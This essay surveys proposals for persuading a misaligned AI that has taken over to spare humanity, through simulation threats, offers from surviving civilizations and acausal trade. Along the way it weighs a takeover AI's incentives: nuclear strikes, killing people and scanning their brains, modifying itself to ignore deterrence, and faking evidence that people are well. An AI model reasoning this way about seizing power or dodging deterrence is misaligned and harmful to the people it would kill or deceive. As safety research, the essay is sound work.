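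Another commenter, Ape in the coat, compared the scheme to an unfair bet. Someone tosses a coin, looks at it, and offers you 99 to 1 odds on heads. You should be suspicious, because the other person knows how the coin landed and you don't. Survivors likewise know they are in base reality, while the AI has to guess whether it is. But the comparison fails in one important respect, because the person with the coin profits when you lose, whereas the survivors deal only with AIs in their own simulations, and those AIs gain. An AI in base reality loses a planet, but if the price condition holds, its policy of accepting still gets it more planets overall.

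### Whether a reward can be a threat

Nelson's first scheme relied on a threat, and Soares expects agents that follow logical decision theory not to give in to threats. *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* gives rough numbers for his example of the AI that cares only about its reward signal. If the AI is known to give in, people create many copies of it, with an average reward of about 0.5, whereas if it is known to refuse, there will probably be only one copy, with a reward of 1.

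People might insist that they would punish the copies anyway. For this to work, they would have to see clearly that the AI never gives in and still spend resources punishing it. Soares thinks anyone who defends the threat by saying it might succeed has already lost, because they are admitting they would have no reason to carry it out against an AI that refuses. If an AI gave in to people who really were that irrational, other agents would have a reason to damage their own reasoning, hide the evidence and make the same threat.

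A LessWrong commenter took the same attitude to threats against simulated people. If told that they were either real or a copy that would suffer unless it complied, the commenter would answer "Bring on the torture!", reasoning that the copies would put up with it so that the original could win. Someone replied that this makes sense only if all that matters is what happens to the original. Nelson's first AI doesn't meet that condition, because it counts simulated calculations too.

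Another reply suggested a compromise in which an agent gives outcomes in simulations a thousandth of the weight of real ones. In Nelson's coin puzzle, sparing people lowers the AI's payoff from 1 to 0.999. At even odds of being in a simulation, an AI with this discount would gain 0.5 × 0.001 × 0.999, or 0.0004995, by sparing people and lose 0.5 × 0.001, or 0.0005, so it would refuse by a narrow margin.

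Matolcsi tries to avoid making threats by ensuring that even an uncooperative AI is better off for having been created. This is one reason why he lets uncooperative AIs survive with a probability of up to 25%, if they want to, instead of always switching them off. Whether this works depends on how an AI adds up outcomes across its copies.

Suppose an AI takes over in base reality and is certain to survive there. Survivors in another branch of equal measure run nine simulations of it. They let a simulated copy survive if it does everything they ask, and otherwise give it a 25% chance of surviving. The table ignores the small sacrifice the AI makes in base reality by complying.

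| | Survivors do nothing | AI complies | AI refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of copies that survive | 1 | 10 | 3.25 |
| Average chance of survival per copy | 100% | 100% | 32.5% |

An AI that wants as many copies of itself as possible to survive gains from the simulations even if it refuses, so the scheme is an offer to it. An AI that cares instead about the share of its copies that survive starts at 100%, and the simulations can only lower that share, which is why Soares called the scheme a threat to this kind of AI. He added that survivors would have no reason to approach such an AI if they knew it would refuse. Matolcsi answered that he was trying to deal with paperclip maximizers, not this kind of AI, and his defense holds for paperclip maximizers.

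### AIs that ignore the argument

An AI might also fail to respond to an offer that would benefit it. Nelson's *Things that could go wrong* lists six ways in which an AI could be "deterrence-proof":

- It destroys the world before it has thought about simulations.
- Its reasoning differs from ideal reasoning in a way that makes it reject the idea.
- Its makers are sure that their own world is real, so they program the AI to assume the same.
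- An evolutionary process produces it, and that process favors AIs that act as if they were not in a simulation.
- It decides to create a large number of simulated copies of itself.
- Its goals refer only to things outside any simulation, or tell it never to let anyone manipulate it with rewards or punishments.

Nelson considered the first four irrational, in the sense that AIs in this situation would on average achieve more of their goals if they accepted that they might be in a simulation. But irrational AIs can still kill people. He thought his strategy had a small but not negligible chance of working, and was worth pursuing because so much was at stake.

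*Things that could go wrong (version 2)* says that humans never change their behavior because of simulation arguments, and that the reasons for this might apply to many other powerful minds, perhaps all of them. Matolcsi has a similar worry. He guesses that an AI too stubborn to consider the argument would also be unable to plan a takeover, but notes that some people who are very shrewd in politics would never take a simulation argument seriously.

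Publishing the offer may not help much either. One commenter expected an AI that found it in its training data to mostly ignore it, since the data also contains a lot of nonsense. A message impressive enough for the AI to believe would have to come from a powerful being, and the AI would then be acting on its knowledge that such a being existed in its world. An AI that never got such a message would be unaffected.

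Some commenters thought that an AI open to such arguments would never manage to take over, because other parties could exploit the same weakness and it would soon lose everything. Greenblatt replied that the AI isn't being exploited here, since the trade gets it more resources in expectation. This reply applies to an AI that accepts because it expects to gain more than it gives up, but not to one that would accept any story about simulators.

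A commenter on Nelson's scheme suggested that a rogue AI should change its own code so that it can't understand such threats, before it first looks at the outside world. People who simulate the AI would then find that it can't respond to threats, so they would have no reason to threaten it. Someone replied that people could resolve to carry out the threat anyway, in which case an AI that foresaw this might decide not to change its code.

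Another commenter worked out when blinding would pay against people who carry out the threat regardless. Let G be the AI's chance of finishing its calculation if it leaves Earth alone, B its chance if it uses Earth for computing, and N the chance that it is not in a simulation. A blind AI always uses Earth and succeeds only in base reality, so it should blind itself if

B × N > G.

If Earth's resources would raise the AI's chance of success from 98% to 99%, it should blind itself only when it is at least 99% sure that it is not in a simulation. The commenter concluded that nobody should build an AI that doesn't believe the simulation argument.

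Rewards don't create the same incentive. A paperclip maximizer that makes itself unable to understand Matolcsi's offer gains no protection and gives up the planets it might have received. It would have a reason to do this only if it couldn't distinguish offers from threats, or if it expected to meet far more threats than offers.

### What different decision theories recommend

A newer argument does without an offer from survivors altogether. An AI that expects to meet aliens, or other AIs, might spare its makers so that those strangers will trust it. The argument's author goes through the main decision theories to see what each would recommend:

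- A causal reasoner spares people only if it sees a way for this to help it, such as by avoiding retaliation from aliens who disapprove of killing one's makers. Once people stop being useful, it has no reason to keep them.
- An evidential reasoner might spare people because doing so would be good news about its prospects with other civilizations. But it might also kill them, if it thinks that ruthless AIs do best and that killing them would be evidence of being one.
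- An updateless or functional reasoner has the strongest reason to spare people. Its choice is linked to the choices of similar AIs elsewhere, and it may prefer a universe where such AIs are restrained enough to cooperate with.

The author doesn't claim that any of this is likely, but it is a useful check on the other schemes. It shows that an AI doesn't have to be updateless to have a selfish reason for mercy, and that the evidential version can easily give it a reason against mercy instead.

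Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested that advanced AIs could establish trust more directly by inspecting each other's minds or by jointly building a third AI that both trust. An AI that could do this wouldn't need living humans as evidence that it is trustworthy. The author replies that letting a stranger inspect one's mind is risky when the stranger may be more capable or hiding something. An AI could offer the fact that its makers are alive and well as evidence without exposing its mind.

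However, the evidence might not be very convincing. An AI that owns galaxies gives up so little by keeping one planet of people that aliens might learn almost nothing from it, just as we learn little about a billionaire's character from a small donation. Aliens might also be unable to tell whether the people are really doing well. A friend of the author's asked what would happen if the AI forced people to smile for the cameras. If faking the evidence is easier than caring for people, the AI might kill them and fake it, and aliens who expected this wouldn't ask for evidence. The author has no strong answer, but suggests that an AI that had really kept its makers alive would welcome inspectors.

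An AI might also work out that it could be in a simulation but not know what to do about it. One LessWrong commenter expects AIs to be good at working this out by default, since it mostly involves mathematics and facts. An AI might be much worse at deciding how much to care about its copies, or whether to answer a threat with a counterthreat, because those decisions involve hard questions in decision theory and ethics. A young AI could then believe that someone is watching it and still make the wrong choice for itself and for the people in its power.

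## What sparing people costs, and whether survivors would pay

Earth is worth almost nothing to an AI that can reach other galaxies. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the reachable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, averaging half the Sun's mass. If there are 10²² stars, Earth's mass is about 6 parts in 10²⁸ of their total mass, and the sunlight that falls on Earth is about 5 parts in 10³⁰ of their total light.

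But an AI that leaves people alive may also lose time and run a greater risk of losing control. Either could be far worse for the AI than giving up a planet.

### Delay

Matolcsi thinks an AI's fastest way into space may be to turn all of Earth into a factory for probes, which would make the planet uninhabitable. An AI that kept people alive there would have to build more slowly, or build somewhere else, such as Mars. During the delay, the expansion of space would carry galaxies out of its reach.

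By Ord's calculation, something that left Earth today at the speed of light could eventually reach any galaxy now within 16.5 billion light years. That radius shrinks by about one light year per year. Since volume depends on the cube of the radius, the share lost in a year is about

3 × 1 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1 in 5.5 billion,

which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies. A delay of a million years loses about 0.02% of the reachable universe, and a delay of 100 million years about 2%. The percentages are nearly the same for probes at any speed from 2% of the speed of light upward. They rest on the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating, and they leave out territory that aliens might take first.

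To account for aliens, Matolcsi estimates that an AI loses at most one part in 100 million for each year of delay. This bound matches a race along a straight line. If the nearest aliens are 100 million light years away and both sides expand at nearly the speed of light, they meet 50 million light years from Earth. An AI that starts a year late meets them half a light year closer to Earth, and so loses one part in 100 million of the distance. In three dimensions the bound is slightly too low, because an AI with aliens at that distance on every side would lose about three parts in 100 million of its volume. With the larger territories that Hanson and colleagues predict, the loss is between about one part in 80 million and one part in 500 million.

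The length of the delay is a guess, but Matolcsi would be surprised if it were more than a year. He also thinks a sensible AI would want to solve its own alignment problem before launching probes it might lose control of, and people could go on living on Earth in the meantime. Ord similarly argues that human expansion is worth delaying by a year if the wait improves the chance of success by even one part in 5 billion. However, an AI could build factories while it was thinking, in which case the two delays would only partly overlap.

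### Danger and deaths during the takeover

In the comments under Matolcsi's post, Habryka worried that leaving people alive would threaten the AI's victory. In every extra year before the AI secured its position, someone might build a rival AI or an asteroid might hit. He agreed that sparing people might take few resources once victory was guaranteed, though he still thought it would take too many to be worth it.

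If leaving people alive raises the AI's chance of losing everything by even one in a million, the AI loses a millionth of everything on average. By Ord's figure, this is as bad as 5,000 years of delay.

Matolcsi accepts that a takeover could be very violent. He doubts that an AI would need to hunt down everyone in Argentina, or would bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason, but he thinks it would use nuclear weapons on the United States if that brought it closer to controlling the world. The penalty for deaths in his scheme does little to prevent this, since the AI would lose only 1.25 planets for killing a billion of eight billion people, while a one-in-a-trillion improvement in its chance of winning is worth at least a billion stars. Survivors could impose larger penalties, but if they hold 1% of the measure, they would have to stake about a tenth of everything they own to outweigh a one-in-a-thousand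 advantage. Such penalties therefore mainly protect people whose deaths would gain the AI almost nothing.

Most of these costs also come early, when the AI is worst at predicting whether distant civilizations will pay. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, suggested that the AI could delay the decision by keeping people alive until it could run powerful simulations of its own, then killing them if it found that nobody would pay. It wouldn't need Earth's share of sunlight until late in its expansion, so waiting would let it avoid giving up that sunlight for nothing. But it would already have accepted the early delay and danger.

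Greenblatt added that an AI could give up much less early on by killing people and scanning their brains, which people don't want. Matolcsi's lower reward for running copies would do little to discourage this. If scanning saves the AI a year, it gains about three galaxies and loses eight planets in reward. The reward for sparing people would have to exceed the reward for running copies by much more to affect the AI's choice.

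### What a millionth buys

If survivors hold 1% of the measure and offer a millionth of their resources, as in Greenblatt's conservative estimate, the AI would get one part in 100 million on average. Under the price condition, this has to exceed 99% of what the AI gives up. The table compares this average with different estimates of that loss.

| What sparing people involves | Share of resources given up | Expected payment ÷ expected loss |
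|---|---|---|
| One planet, no delay | 6 in 10²⁸ | about 10¹⁹ |
| One year's delay, no aliens | 1 in 5 billion | 50 |
| One year's delay, Matolcsi's upper bound | 1 in 100 million | 1.01 |
| One year's delay, aliens 100 million light years away on all sides | 3 in 100 million | 0.34 |
| An extra one-in-a-million risk of losing everything | 1 in a million | 0.01 |

The AI could accept a delay of up to fifty years if the expansion of space were its only concern. It could accept a year and about four days at Matolcsi's bound. It should refuse any delay if aliens were close on every side or if its victory were even slightly at risk.

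Survivors can offer more, and one ten-thousandth of their resources would be just enough to cover the last row. They could also offer much less if they were more common. At 50% of the measure, a millionth of their resources is a hundred times what they need to compensate for a year at Matolcsi's bound. Matolcsi expects that people could quite easily set aside some fraction of one part in ten million. A full ten-millionth would compensate for the year ten times over if survivors hold half the measure, but would cover only a tenth of the loss if they hold 1%.

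Ten planets are therefore far too few for an AI that cares about delay, as Matolcsi acknowledges. If a simulated AI cared about the stars it would lose, he would find out how many it expected to lose and commit to giving it significantly more.

### Whether survivors would want to pay

A millionth of the reachable universe is about 20,000 galaxies. If survivors hold 1% of the measure, there are 99 lost civilizations for each surviving one, so a survivor that gives up a millionth of its universe gives up about 200 galaxies for each Earth it saves. Even if it only compensates the AI for a year's delay, assuming there are no aliens, it gives up three or four galaxies per Earth.

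Soares thinks value grows at least in proportion to resources, which would make this a terrible trade. People who share that view might agree that the victims' deaths would be a tragedy and still think every galaxy could be put to better use.

Matolcsi has some sympathy with this view, more than he used to. He describes his values as a moral parliament, a way of handling moral uncertainty in which each view a person finds plausible gets a share of the seats. The faction that wants as much good in the universe as possible votes against the trade, but the one that doesn't want his friends and their children to die votes for it and holds far more than one in a hundred million of the seats. He said he would give up a galaxy in a world where humanity wins to keep Earth in a world where it loses, which is a little less than a year's delay would require but of the right order of magnitude.

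A rescue requires someone who cares more about preserving civilizations that build misaligned AI than about other uses of the same resources. According to *Implications of ECL*, an AI would have reason to treat its makers better only if some distant actor has this preference. ECL stands for "evidential cooperation in large worlds", the idea that in a big enough universe, helping people with different values is evidence that distant people who reason similarly will help further yours.

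A small minority of survivors could provide the compensation. Matolcsi imagines people dividing the universe equally among everyone now alive. Eighty people out of eight billion would then own one part in 100 million, enough to compensate for a year at his upper bound if survivors and AIs hold equal measure. He adds that they would need somewhat more to leave a margin. Offering a millionth would take the shares of 8,000 people, or a thousandth of the shares of 8 million. It seems very likely that one person in a thousand would give up a thousandth of an inheritance measured in galaxies to save billions of people.

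Whether survivors would pay depends on how they divide what they own. If a single government or AI controls everything and acts on some average of human values, a minority can't pay without the controller's consent. If everyone eventually agrees that value is proportional to resources, there is no minority to pay. Matolcsi doesn't think a future without dissenters, or one that didn't let them spend their own share, would be very glorious.

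Even people who only want as much good as possible might pay an AI that would otherwise fill its universe with something they considered an atrocity. Matolcsi suggests that survivors could offer such an AI quite a lot to commit to avoiding the worst of it, beyond the price of sparing Earth. On this view, the benefit grows with the size of the AI's universe, just as the cost grows with the size of the payment. These people wouldn't have the same reason to pay an AI that made paperclips, because paperclips are merely worthless.

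### Promises to pay later

Matolcsi's main worry about survivors' willingness to help is that he might change his own mind. He is afraid now that AI will kill everyone he loves, so giving up a tiny part of the universe to prevent it seems obviously worthwhile. After a million years of safety, ten planets might seem too much to give up for strangers. He therefore wanted to commit his later self to giving up the planets.

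In the comments under Matolcsi's post, Shlegeris advised against this. He thought people should commit only to considering the argument carefully once advanced AI had arrived safely, and to carrying out the scheme if it still seemed good. He wrote that acausal trade could be "really scary" and saw no need for stronger commitments. Matolcsi replied that a promise to think carefully worried him, because someone no longer in danger might think carefully and decide that only the total amount of good mattered.

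Wei Dai doubted that anyone could make a real commitment even if they wanted to, since nothing people do today would bind them later. He compared Matolcsi's promise to that of a child who vows to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, then ignores the vow as an adult. Another commenter, Ben Pace, had known a few adults who made promises like this to themselves, though he wouldn't expect most people to keep them.

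Matolcsi thought the comparison supported his view. He expected that the adult would usually pay if the child had solemnly promised only one hundred-millionth of the fortune, which would be ten cents for someone with $10 million. Wei Dai answered that small fractions feel trivial to us because extra money does us less and less good, but that this would not be true of people in the far future who were spending resources directly on what they ultimately valued. To them, one hundred-millionth of the reachable universe would be 200 galaxies' worth of whatever they cared about, and they might not think they owed their former selves anything.

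Wei Dai's objection seems right about people whose values have become proportional to resources. Their only reason to give up resources would be the promise itself. For someone whose values are still mixed, as Matolcsi's are now, the promise could matter because the decision might otherwise be close. Many of the people who made these promises may also still be alive to keep them.

The AI doesn't need to be certain that survivors will reward it for sparing people. One commenter, avturchin, thought a young AI would put the chance at about 50% and still accept. A 50% chance halves the expected reward, so the fifty-to-one margin for a year's delay without aliens falls to about twenty-five to one, and the margin at Matolcsi's upper bound disappears. Survivors can make up for the AI's doubt by offering more. *Making deals with early schemers*, a paper on bargains with misaligned AIs that people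 might soon build, recommends more generous terms for the same reason.

After the discussion, Matolcsi revised his pledge. He agreed with Shlegeris that nobody should make a very direct commitment, because of the danger of blackmail. He promised instead that if humanity won and he lived to see it, he would remember how scary it had been. Earlier in the thread he had suggested a more definite promise, which would be harder to evade. He would carry out the scheme if no serious new drawbacks had appeared and the costs and benefits were still roughly what they had seemed in 2024.

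Nelson's Open Promise, described earlier, specifies more clearly how much people would spend, but less clearly what they would spend it on. It caps spending at about one part in 100,000 of their resources, so survivors with 1% of the measure could offer an AI up to one part in 10 million on average. That is about ten times what a year would require at Matolcsi's bound. Nelson also exempted people from doing anything they or their society considered blatantly unethical.

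Nelson's promise could fail in the case where Matolcsi most wants protection. Nelson measures the required benefit by "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. If people with that knowledge valued the future in proportion to its resources, saving one planet in each lost branch might fall far short of the required benefit. An AI asked to find a qualifying promise could then report that there wasn't one, and nobody would owe anything.

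*Things that could go wrong (version 2)* describes a related danger, a "credibility gap", in which people may no longer want to honor what they endorsed earlier. If the policy was vague, they may fulfill it in the most convenient way, which achieves nothing. Matolcsi's revised pledge has this weakness, since he could fulfill it by remembering that he had been scared and then keeping his planets. Nelson's list also includes the opposite possibility, that promises are unnecessary because a friendly AI's decision theory leads it to give up the resources anyway, even against people's wishes at the time.

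Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that waiting also has a downside, because some deals benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out. Those deals are no longer available if people insist on thinking everything through first. The insurance agreement among civilizations could be one of them, because a civilization that has learned it was always going to succeed no longer needs insurance. Shlegeris's advice offers the best protection against a bad bargain, but it may also rule out deals like this one.

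However, *Implications of ECL* warns about commitment races, in which each party rushes to commit first to gain bargaining power, and everyone may end up worse off. A promise that sets a fixed upper limit but leaves the method open seems a reasonable compromise. It protects the money from a later change of mind, if anything can, without committing anyone to a scheme they don't yet understand.

People who want to trade with AIs on Earth can sometimes avoid the problem. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends prioritizing deals that both sides can complete soon and verify. A rescue can't work this way, because the AI has to spare people before any survivors can pay. A commenter on *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* also pointed out that an AI company can't guarantee it will control any resources in the far future, and worried that its long-term promises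 might make human promises less credible. Individuals who pledge planets today can't guarantee they will control them either, and their pledges could have the same effect.

Breaking promises to early AIs might also be bad news about other civilizations, because, as a reader of Redwood Research's blog argued, it suggests that civilizations like our own probably break their promises too. The reader thought this would matter only if keeping promises made AIs in other universes more willing to trade, and wasn't sure that it did. In a rescue, keeping promises would matter, because an AI's decision depends on whether it expects survivors to give it something in return.

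### The ethics of the simulations

If survivors use simulations to make the offer, they may have to create a great many people. Suppose survivors hold 1% of the measure and each surviving civilization runs 1,000 simulations, which by Matolcsi's way of counting gives an AI about a 91% chance of being in one. With eight billion people in each simulation, every surviving civilization creates 8 trillion people and saves about 800 billion in its 99 lost branches, or about ten simulated people for each person saved. When simulated and real populations are the same size, this ratio equals the odds an AI gives to being in a simulation, so a scheme that is more convincing to the AI puts more people through a takeover.

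If the AIs accepted the offer, they would spare most of the simulated people. But those people would still live through illness, grief and war in a world built to influence an AI. Matolcsi concedes that the afterlife he would give them may not be enough. Not everyone thinks later happiness can make up for every harm, and it may be hard to guarantee that people will be grateful while leaving them free to feel otherwise. He would therefore rather use actors or unconscious imitations.

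Such imitations may not be possible. Matolcsi thought his own consciousness was some evidence that he wasn't in a simulation of the kind he would build. Stephen Fowler objected that an exact but unconscious copy of Matolcsi would reach the same conclusion. Another commenter, green_leaf, believed that no such copy could exist, because anything that processed information as a person does would be conscious. Survivors need only imitations that a young AI can't tell from real people, not exact copies. Imitating people's behavior may be enough if the AI watches from a distance, but if it scans their brains, survivors might have to give the imitations working minds.

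Matolcsi's fallback of letting life evolve on real planets has a larger problem, because animals would suffer for hundreds of millions of years before any AI appeared. He says people would first have to work out how to do it ethically. Soares's alternative of waiting for independently evolved aliens creates no new victims, but the survivors would have to watch those aliens suffer and die throughout their history without helping, because intervening might reveal the survivors to the AI.

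Under Matolcsi's rule, survivors would also have to give the AI an existence it was glad of, even if it refused to cooperate. Survivors might also hold back for their own safety. *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* includes the possibility that a simulated AI escapes and causes a catastrophe for the civilization running it. If the chance of losing everything this way were one in a million, survivors would lose as much, on average, as they would by giving up a millionth of their resources.

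An AI that knows about these concerns can discount the offer accordingly. If it thinks that only one surviving civilization in ten would be willing to run the simulations, and the rest would pay nothing, the offer of a millionth is worth a tenth as much. The discounted offer is still worth about five times the cost of a year's delay without aliens, but only a tenth of the cost at Matolcsi's bound. Survivors could avoid most of the moral problem by predicting the AI's choice without creating the AI, but this would work only on AIs that accept a trade without simulations.

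The people most willing to give up galaxies to save one Earth are those who care more about particular individuals than about the total amount of good. But they are also likely to be the most troubled by creating trillions of other individuals as part of the offer.
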